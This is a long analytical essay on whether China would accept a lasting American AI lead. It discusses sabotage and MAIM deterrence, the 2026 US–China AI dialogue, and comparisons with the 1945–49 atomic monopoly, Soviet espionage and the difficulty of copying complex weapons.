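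Washington could promise not to use its advantage against China, but it would face a commitment problem, because it could later break the promise. A president also cannot bind the next one, and private companies own the models. Chinese officials can read Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" and Amodei's call for democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. They also have few ways to check American intentions because, as China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, points out, AI is complex, opaque and changes quickly.

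### What each response would cost

Accepting the lead would do China the least harm at the start. It would keep its nuclear weapons, go on trading and use models a year or two old, which may be good enough for most purposes. The larger losses would come later, and the leader would decide how large they were. In the bargaining model's invented example, the trailing side starts with 0.5 of the benefits and can keep at most 0.3 once the lead has arrived. A trailing state could limit the danger by preparing for the worst. It could follow the advice Frelinger and Mueller give the United States, which is to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and find ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces.

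Catching up would protect China's independence, but using American chips to do it faster means depending on them. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese AI companies, which badly want the computing power, but as of May 2026 Beijing was holding up the purchases. Lee describes a dispute between officials who want faster AI development and security hawks who will tolerate American chips only until China can make its own. Aidan Powers-Riggs, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the chips' supply chain runs through Taiwan, which makes depending on them even harder for Beijing to accept. Much of the appeal of stealing models is that it avoids some of the wait for Chinese chips and some of the dependence on American ones.

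China can also bargain, because American industry needs its rare earths and other critical minerals. It suspended its export controls on these minerals until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thinks both governments have overused export controls, since each one invites retaliation and the damage spreads to companies and allies. Using this leverage is also likely to weaken it, because it gives American buyers a reason to find other suppliers, although Triolo doubts that they can replace Chinese supplies quickly.

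Using force would be by far the most dangerous choice. An approaching American lead in AI might make a war over Taiwan more tempting to China, because American labs depend on chips made there. But the war would also cut off Chinese buyers, and it could become nuclear.

Sabotage falls between submitting and fighting. Suppose it has a probability *r* of stopping the lead, in which case the trailing side keeps its half, and an expected cost *s* in retaliation and lost trade. If acceptance leaves the trailing side with 0.3, sabotage is worth

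0.3 + 0.2r − s

The table compares this with the alternatives, using the same invented numbers as before and a second, higher cost of war.

| Choice | Value to the trailing side |
|---|---:|
| Accept the lead | 0.30 |
| War before the lead arrives, costing 0.1 | 0.35 |
| War before the lead arrives, costing 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Sabotage with even odds, costing 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Sabotage with even odds, costing 0.12 | 0.28 |

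The larger loss from war is the more realistic assumption for nuclear powers, and it makes fighting the worst choice. Sabotage can still be the best choice if the leader cannot make the trailing side lose much by it. Nuclear strategists call this pattern the stability–instability paradox. When two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to hurt each other in smaller ways. The calculation makes sabotage look better than it is, though, because a successful operation usually delays a project instead of ending it, so the trailing side would have to keep sabotaging and accept the losses each time.

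### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage a state's attempt to monopolize superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the attempt would threaten rivals either way, because everyone would be in danger if the state lost control of the system, and the other states would be at its mercy if it kept control.

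"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would try to disable a state's bid for an AI monopoly before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme case physically attack data centers, though the paper describes this last step as probably unnecessary. Since attacking such a project is much easier than protecting it, a state should expect its bid to fail and so should not make one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

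AI computing is hard to protect partly because the hardware needs a physical site. By one estimate, a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction.

Aschenbrenner's national project is the kind of target that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. The paper objects to a similar plan, the proposed American Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites would easily spot it and because it assumes China would "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance".

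MAIM's implications for a lead of 12 to 24 months are less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can overpower its rivals in most ways but their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", in which those deterrents fail. They write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, but they don't say how large. China might tolerate a lead that left its deterrent intact, but its leaders would have to judge, from outside and in advance, whether the lead would grow beyond that point.

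The historical examples in the paper give only modest support to its prediction. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became established nuclear powers. The Stuxnet cyberattack did go ahead, but its target was Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China would be sabotaging a stronger state that has them.

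### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know roughly what the other is building. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show whether it is serving a chatbot or training a system meant to take over AI research. If a government guesses wrong, it may miss a real bid for monopoly or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out these inspections and protect each site's secrets by reporting only whether it was obeying the rules. They admit this is speculative. Each government would also need to trust an inspector that the other might have tampered with.

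Even with good information, a rival would still have to decide which projects justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear fully autonomous AI research, and they calculate that even a tenfold speedup would squeeze a decade of progress into a year. But labs can hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a rival could say that it had become fully autonomous. The nuclear age had a clearer marker, since a test explosion is hard to miss. The paper's remedy is for governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to separate destabilizing projects from ordinary commercial ones. That would reduce misunderstandings, but an ambitious state would also learn how far it could safely go.

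Escalation seems the most serious problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, partly because it would slow both sides, but warns that deterrence could lead to military conflict. If labs became very hard to hack or infiltrate, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation".

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear missiles. They also want data centers to be far from cities, and governments to use cyberattacks before anything more violent. The treaty is not an entirely reassuring precedent, since the United States withdrew from it in 2002. They prefer covert sabotage, which causes less diplomatic trouble but cannot deter a government that has not noticed it. A lab that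 knows it is a target may also blame a rival for an ordinary technical failure.

The proposal also conflicts with the effort to lock in a lead. Stronger security at American labs would make both theft and sabotage harder. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect models against terrorists and insiders, but they think security against a superpower is implausible and that attempting it would raise the risk of escalation. By their reasoning, a leader that seemed about to shut China out completely would invite an attack.

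MAIM is therefore more persuasive as a warning to a state that wants a monopoly than as a plan for keeping the peace. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and hope that states would use the time to work out how to verify agreements. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr seeks a less dangerous route, proposing that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

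Governments' beliefs about the value of an AI lead may matter as much as its actual value. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor led participants through an AI crisis facing the United States. Participants who thought the first country to reach advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response. The exercises tested American policy, so they are only indirect evidence about China, but there is little reason to expect Chinese officials to be calmer about coming second. Advocates who describe a democratic lead in AI as decisive may make it harder for Beijing to accept that lead.

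### Two readings of "strategic stability"

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Strategic stability usually means that neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first, which is a form of stability as peace. Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House mostly presented the summit as a set of practical deals, with new boards to manage trade and investment disputes.

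In his version, Foreign Minister Wang Yi also wanted competition to stay within "proper limits", and each side to respect the other's core interests and recognize its path of development. Taiwan came first among China's core interests. Xi warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict, but the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

Neither version amounts to Chinese consent to a lasting American lead. Wang's is particularly hard to reconcile with a lead that depends on denying China chips, because the denial is meant to slow China's development. The new trade board will do little about this, since it seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods" and exclude AI and advanced semiconductors. Liu thinks Xi mainly wanted to gain time to strengthen China's position. If so, his willingness to deal with Trump is a sign of patience, and we can infer little from it about whether he accepts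 second place.

Chinese suspicion extends to American warnings about the dangers of AI. According to China-US Focus, many in China see the US-led framework for AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances, and believe the US uses talk of security to conceal an intention to contain China's development. The suspicion makes sense whatever Americans intend, because if both countries stopped improving their models, the one ahead would stay ahead. A slowdown can therefore look to the trailing side like a way to lock in the lead, unless the terms let it catch up, in which case the leader has less reason to agree. Amodei's case for chip controls as a way to gain time is close to what Chinese critics suspect.

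Beijing has warned of the dangers too, citing miscalculation, lost trust and escalation in a 2021 position paper on military AI. A publication from Tsinghua CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that talk of an "AI race" makes cooperation politically difficult because it can look like conceding an advantage. It recommends small, practical steps over a grand bargain and cites Cold War hotlines and arms control. These sources are better evidence of what China wants foreigners to hear than of what its leaders say in private. But Lee thinks the worry about Mythos gave Beijing an incentive to support rules on cyberattacks and crisis communication, which suggests that the public concern is at least partly real.

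### What the September summit produced

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. Shortly before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The leaders then agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China's account of the meeting says that "AI must be kept under human control", which goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

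The two sides described the talks differently. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, said the leaders had decided to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's report still referred to AI. It also described the broader relationship as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", while the title of the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), mentions fairness and reciprocity but not respect. The omission may matter because Beijing had asked in May for respect for its core interests.

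*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares these measures to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to make rivals more transparent to each other and prevent accidental escalation. It argues that they are not arms control. They include no verification or enforcement, do not restrain either country's AI development, and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. They are still worth having, because a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating accidental damage in China by an American AI system as an attack. But a government that was secretly sabotaging its rival would be unlikely to use the channel to admit it, and nothing in the agreement would stop the United States from exploiting a large lead. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the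 questions the leaders left unresolved.

### When resistance might be pointless

Much of the danger described so far comes from a lead that is small or still growing. Wohlforth would expect China to stop resisting once the gap was clear and wide enough, and in the bargaining example, too, a trailing side concedes peacefully if the lead already exists. A very large lead might also defeat sabotage. If American AI defended American networks so well that sabotage had only a one-in-ten chance of success, it would be worthwhile in the example only if it cost less than 0.02. American AI might also make saboteurs easier to identify and punish.

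Hendrycks and colleagues could accept all of this, because they claim that rivals would act before the leader reached that position. The dispute is largely about whether a state can get through the dangerous period, and much depends on how quickly and visibly it does so. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on related questions, including how much of the risk comes from the ambiguous period before AGI exists.

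China's behavior as the gap grows would help show who is right. If a wide lead discourages resistance, then beyond some point Beijing should care less about independence. It might buy American chips in quantity even if that hurts its own chipmakers, spend less on trying to match American models, and ask for less over Taiwan and American alliances. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a widening gap should make China work harder and take more risks, including trying to stop American projects as well as copy them. Theft alone would not show which view is right, because copying a rival's models makes sense for almost any state that can do it cheaply.

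The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Beijing held up purchases of the H200, as a government that still expects to compete would. Yet its concern about Mythos seems to have made it more interested in talks, which counts against the idea that a frightening American advance automatically provokes sabotage. Neither episode is a fair test of how Beijing would react to a locked-in lead, because the lead in 2026 was a matter of months and Mythos was not a bid for a monopoly. A government that expected to close the gap within a few years would probably do what China has done, which is to build its own chips while keeping Washington talking.

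## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, which put the Soviet Union in roughly the position that China would occupy under a locked-in American lead in AI. Stalin had to decide whether to accept the monopoly, bargain over it or catch up. He caught up in four years, with help from spies. We can use the case to test whether a technological lead keeps the peace and how theft affects that lead. It is an imperfect test of the first question, because the United States had a monopoly on one weapon but not a preponderance of power.

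### Few bombs and fewer bombers

The table compares the official count of American bombs with the war plans described in *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026). The count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | Bombs | War plan | What the plan called for |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | – | – |
| 1946 | 9 | Pincher | Attacks on oil production in 17 cities |
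| 1947 | 13 | Broiler | 34 bombs on 24 cities, repeated if necessary |
| 1948 | 50 | Halfmoon | At least 70 bombs |
| 1949 | 170 | Trojan | 147 bombs on 70 cities |
| 1950 | 299 | Offtackle | 220 bombs on 104 cities in the first stage |

NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by an American environmental group, gives higher figures of 32 bombs in 1947 and 235 in 1949. By either count, the arsenal was tiny until 1948.

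War planners often didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and hid the numbers from most officers, so the war plan Broiler assumed that at least 100 would be available. Delivering the bombs was an even bigger problem. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had 22 aircraft that could carry one, and crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some targets. Their target folders were out of date. Another plan, Halfmoon, depended on bases in the Cairo–Suez area, which had only one runway long enough for the bombers. Even in 1949, only 44 percent of the command's aircraft were ready for combat. Early in 1950, military evaluators concluded that it could fly a third of the missions in the war plan Offtackle and would lose half its bombers in a daylight raid.

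Secrecy made the monopoly look stronger than it was. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in a 1949 speech that Americans could not tell whether they had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The Soviets may have known more than he did, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet spy, was a liaison to the commission in 1947 and 1948.

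### What the spies gave Moscow

The first important intelligence came from Britain in October 1941, when an agent in London, probably the civil servant John Cairncross, sent Moscow a secret report that found a uranium bomb feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, suspected a trap, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was also closing in on Moscow, and almost a year passed before Stalin ordered even a small research project.

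The best-placed spies worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who arrived with a group of British scientists, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who volunteered at 19, supplied less, but the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* calls his material an important confirmation of Fuchs's. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on what he learned from his work there. None of them knew about the other two. Historians identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, only seventy years later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

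Fuchs and Hall warned the Soviet Union that the gun design for an atomic bomb wouldn't work with plutonium. In this design, the simplest one, a gun fires one piece of nuclear metal into another, but plutonium starts to react before the pieces have come together properly. The Americans discovered the problem in 1944 and switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, consider the warning the most valuable thing that Fuchs and Hall supplied.

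Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, couldn't tell his colleagues where such knowledge came from. According to a profile of Holloway's work by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars and let other physicists pursue them, and they came to admire his intuition.

He and Beria also had to verify the intelligence. They set up separate teams that compared the stolen results with Soviet work to test both. When Fuchs sent American ideas about a hydrogen bomb in 1948, one group of theorists saw them and another, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Beria distrusted his own scientists too. Just after the Soviet test in 1949, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether the Soviet one had looked the same.

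### How much time the theft saved

The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 1994 that some estimates were about two years. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved roughly two to three years. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves.

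A bomb needs both a design and several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, so a better design saves no time once a project is waiting for plutonium. Wellerstein points out that producing the fissile material is most of the work in building a bomb. The spies supplied some information about production, but Soviet engineers had to solve most of the problems on their own. They had to shut down their first production reactor because of technical trouble, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

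The Soviet program's worst shortage was of uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that Soviet forces were about to occupy. But Soviet scientists found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reportedly said that it saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. That is close to the lower estimates of the time saved by all Soviet espionage, although the uranium may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year.

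Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the Soviet atomic project the state's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. That year the Soviets discovered large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Few governments could have imposed such a program on a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people.

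The Americans revealed a good deal about the bomb themselves. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it worked, and six days later the US government published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leo Szilard thought the report clearly marked "the road along which any other nations will have to travel".

### American forecasts and the Soviet test

The Soviet Union successfully tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, two years later than Kurchatov had originally promised but earlier than Washington expected. Groves had told Congress in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that it would take five. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not succeed "for a long time to come".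 The CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the agency repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the test.

Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Groves knew how hard the plants had been to build and that he controlled the uranium. He was right about the obstacles but did not expect Stalin to force an impoverished economy to overcome them. He also seems to have ignored espionage, although he knew more about it than most. Many others kept saying "five years" as the years went by. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union who could correct these predictions.

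According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Moscow meant to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own program. But on September 3 an American weather plane picked up unusual radioactivity between Japan and Alaska, and Truman announced the test on September 23. Without such flights, Washington might have continued to believe that it still had a monopoly.

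### Whether the monopoly restrained Moscow

Iran is the best case for the bomb having restrained Stalin. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and stayed beyond the agreed deadline of March 2, 1946. They left by May, after strong American protests. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Stalin also expected an oil concession in return for leaving, which Iran's prime minister had agreed to and the Iranian parliament later rejected. The crisis shows that Stalin would back down over a country he didn't consider vital, but it is weak evidence that the bomb was the reason.

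In Eastern Europe, which mattered much more to Stalin, the monopoly achieved very little. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly threatened to pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" if the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, kept stalling. Molotov did not give way, and their conference ended without an agreement. Bulgaria had postponed an election that August after Western protests, but a communist-led coalition won it in November. By the spring of 1948 communists controlled Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

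Holloway has a good explanation for this failure. Besides building his own bomb, Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage from theirs. He believed that giving in to intimidation once would invite more of it, so he criticized Molotov for being too soft on the West. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with "weak nerves". The monopoly may therefore have made him harder to bargain with.

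In June 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and Truman told his military to plan for a conventional war. Soviet forces did not attack the airlift that supplied the city. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, having gained little. The blockade had helped persuade Western governments to form NATO.

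Stalin was willing to cause a crisis over Berlin but not to start a war. We would expect this if the bomb deterred him, but also if he did not want a war in the first place. Holloway thinks that Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and hoped to avoid one until then. The historian Barton Bernstein, a contributor to Schweber et al., doubts that the bomb deterred anything important, because Stalin probably had no plans for military expansion.

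Stalin saw the Americans sending their soldiers home and did not expect them to attack soon, but he feared that they would use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. He never seriously considered accepting a permanent American monopoly. Sakharov later defended his work on the Soviet weapons by arguing that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

### Why Washington did not strike first

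Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country outside its alliances that began to build weapons. Truman's government never adopted this as policy. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested in August 1950 that the country might start a war to compel peace, the administration quickly disavowed his remarks.

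One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its monopoly was that it probably would not have won quickly. According to an optimistic American study in 1949, an atomic offensive would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, which would not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly on these grounds. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

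A limited strike on the Soviet atomic project was hardly more practical, because American intelligence knew too little about where the plants were. Truman was also uneasy about the bomb and worried that even visible rearmament might provoke Moscow. He held the fiscal 1950 military budget below $15 billion, though the armed services had asked for almost twice that.

In Powell's model, a declining state has a motive to attack only if it sees the shift in power coming. This may be another reason the United States did not start a preventive war. The CIA expected the monopoly to last until about 1953, so waiting seemed to carry little risk. A more accurate forecast would have strengthened the case for war, although the shortage of bombs and bombers would still have counted against it.

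### After the monopoly

The United States lost its monopoly in 1949 but kept a very large lead. Its stockpile grew to 1,169 weapons in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960. Holloway thinks the Soviet arsenal was about a tenth as large for most of that period. He recalls a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its 1953 arsenal but could have turned the country into a radioactive desert with its 1957 arsenal. American nuclear superiority was therefore most dangerous to Moscow several years after the Soviets copied the first bomb.

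The Soviet test affected the timing of the hydrogen bomb. At the end of October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build it. Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, after a dispute that Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* traces through the commission, the military and Congress. But physicists at Los Alamos had been working on the idea since the war, so the United States might well have built the weapon later even if its monopoly had lasted.

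Soviet physicists were also working on a hydrogen bomb, and in the summer of 1949 they advised Beria that one was probably possible. He did nothing until Truman announced the American program, then immediately asked for draft orders, which Stalin signed before the end of February 1950. Each government had already done research, but the other's announcement turned that research into an urgent national program.

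NSC-68, which recommended roughly tripling the military budget, was another response to the Soviet test. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The war made the program politically possible. American rearmament persuaded Stalin that a larger war might come soon, and he authorized a big build-up of Eastern European armies.

The Soviet bomb, which ended the monopoly in 1949, probably made Stalin somewhat bolder, but we cannot tell whether he would have approved the North Korean invasion of South Korea without it. He had refused to approve an invasion in 1949 and then agreed to one in early 1950. A Soviet summary of his talks that April with Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, mentions the Soviet bomb as a reason to expect the United States to stay out. But between his refusal and his approval, communists had also won the civil war in China, and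 American troops had left South Korea. The United States still had about 300 atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had only a handful. If American nuclear power had been holding Stalin back before 1949, a lead of that size should have kept doing so.

In the bargaining model, losing a lead is most dangerous when the leading state has used it to win better terms. The United States had won few by 1949, so Stalin had little to demand back. Most of the immediate reaction to the end of the monopoly came from the United States.

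### Bombs, factories and model weights

Groves's control of uranium resembles the present controls on advanced chips. In both cases the leader could not keep the underlying science secret, so it tried to slow a rival by denying it a scarce input. Uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments searched for it, whereas China has the harder task of learning to manufacture the chips it lacks. Even so, American officials could repeat Groves's mistake of judging a rival by what its economy would do under normal conditions.

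Artificial general intelligence is also harder to forecast than the Soviet bomb was. Gordin points out that the forecasters of the 1940s were watching one adversary try to build a device they already understood. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence do not agree on what they are predicting.

The analogy is weakest in what a thief obtains. Fuchs supplied a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to build mines, reactors and chemical plants before it could make a weapon. Someone who copies a model's weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The thief can also start testing the model within hours, whereas Beria needed years and several teams of physicists to be sure that his spies were right. The Soviet test also left fallout that an aircraft could collect, while a government could run a stolen model in an ordinary data center without leaving a comparable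 trace.

On the other hand, stolen model weights lose their value faster than a stolen bomb design. The 1945 design was still good enough to make the Soviet Union a nuclear power in 1949, but an AI model can fall well behind the frontier within a year, so a rival that relied on theft would have to keep stealing. Soviet scientists also learned a great deal by repeating the American work. By 1955 they had tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, apparently without stealing the design. A state that only ran a copied model would learn much less about how to build the next one.

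## Technology theft as a cheap form of balancing

Soviet spies saved Stalin time on the atomic bomb, but he still had to pay for the mines, reactors and plants. The durability of any lead depends partly on how much rivals can save by stealing. Wohlforth and Brooks expected American primacy to last partly because matching it would cost too much and take too long. Theft lowers the cost of internal balancing, and if the savings are large, unipolarity should end sooner than Wohlforth and Brooks expected.

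Suppose that matching a rival's weapon costs *R* for research, meaning the work of finding out what works, and *B* for the factories, machines and skilled workers that build it. A state that steals a share *s* of the research results pays

(1 − s)R + B

If research makes up 40 percent of the total and the stolen files contain half of what the researchers learned, the thief saves a fifth of the total. Scholars' disagreements about theft are mostly over how large *s* can be and whether a state that lacks the industry can use the files at all.

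### What stolen blueprints leave out

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying was easy for the battleships of 1906 but is no longer easy for stealth fighters. Many other theorists have assumed that copying is easy. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness", in which latecomers can adopt technology that others paid to develop. Waltz and Gilpin both expected the leading state's weapons to spread to its rivals.

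In "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet," Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying is cheap only if a state can use foreign know-how without first building a specialized industry, and if the know-how travels easily. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with the others, and tiny faults can ruin an aircraft's performance. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easier for radar to detect.

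A state's absorptive capacity is the industry, laboratories and experience it needs before it can use foreign technology. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year. Civilian factories are less help now because few need the precision required for a fighter engine or a submarine propeller. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to copy them.

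Gilli and Gilli end the propeller story there, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union bought better milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with Norwegian controls, in breach of Western export rules. Soviet submarines became quieter, although experts disagree about how much the purchase contributed. A gap in a state's industry holds it back less if someone is willing to sell it the equipment it can't make.

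The other half of their argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers choose among designs by judgment, discover problems by testing, and often can't explain why one solution works. Some fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, whereas more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector now takes only a small part of the organization's knowledge. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States wanted to refurbish old nuclear warheads, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank, because few records existed and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

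Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, that stolen designs may be out of date or omit how the parts fit together and how to produce the materials. He still thought it much better to have the designs than not.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete, including its own. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still caught up within three to five years, largely because its steel, gun and chemical industries were already excellent. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at nearly the same rate.

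China had far more help in copying the American F-22 fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers accessed some fifty terabytes of Pentagon data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia, bought Russian engines and recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies. Yet its J-20 entered service only in 2017, about two decades after work began. The plane had weaker engines than its designers intended and features that made it easier to detect. China spent some $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, and one of the engines meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

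Gilli and Gilli put China's cost advantage from imitation at 14 to 20 percent. But by their own figures, a J-20 at $100–120 million is 16 to 30 percent cheaper than an F-22 at $143 million. Either way, the price of one aircraft is a poor measure of what theft saves, because it also reflects Chinese wages and the aircraft's quality.

I find their evidence more convincing when it concerns states that didn't need to steal. Japan developed its F-2 fighter after decades of working with the United States on weapons, yet the F-2 was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. In 2017 the US Air Force looked into restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped six years earlier. The restart alone would have cost $10 billion. Some of that money would have gone to tools and suppliers rather than to recovering lost knowledge, but a state that steals a design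 has to pay for tools and suppliers too.

Robert Farley, who studies military technology, objected in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that many of the weapons states worry about are simpler than a stealth fighter. Many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles. He thought the battleship Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way. That would make precision-guided munitions a better modern comparison than stealth, and China seems to have mastered them more successfully. He suspected that the legal trade in weapons technology spreads it more effectively than hacking does.

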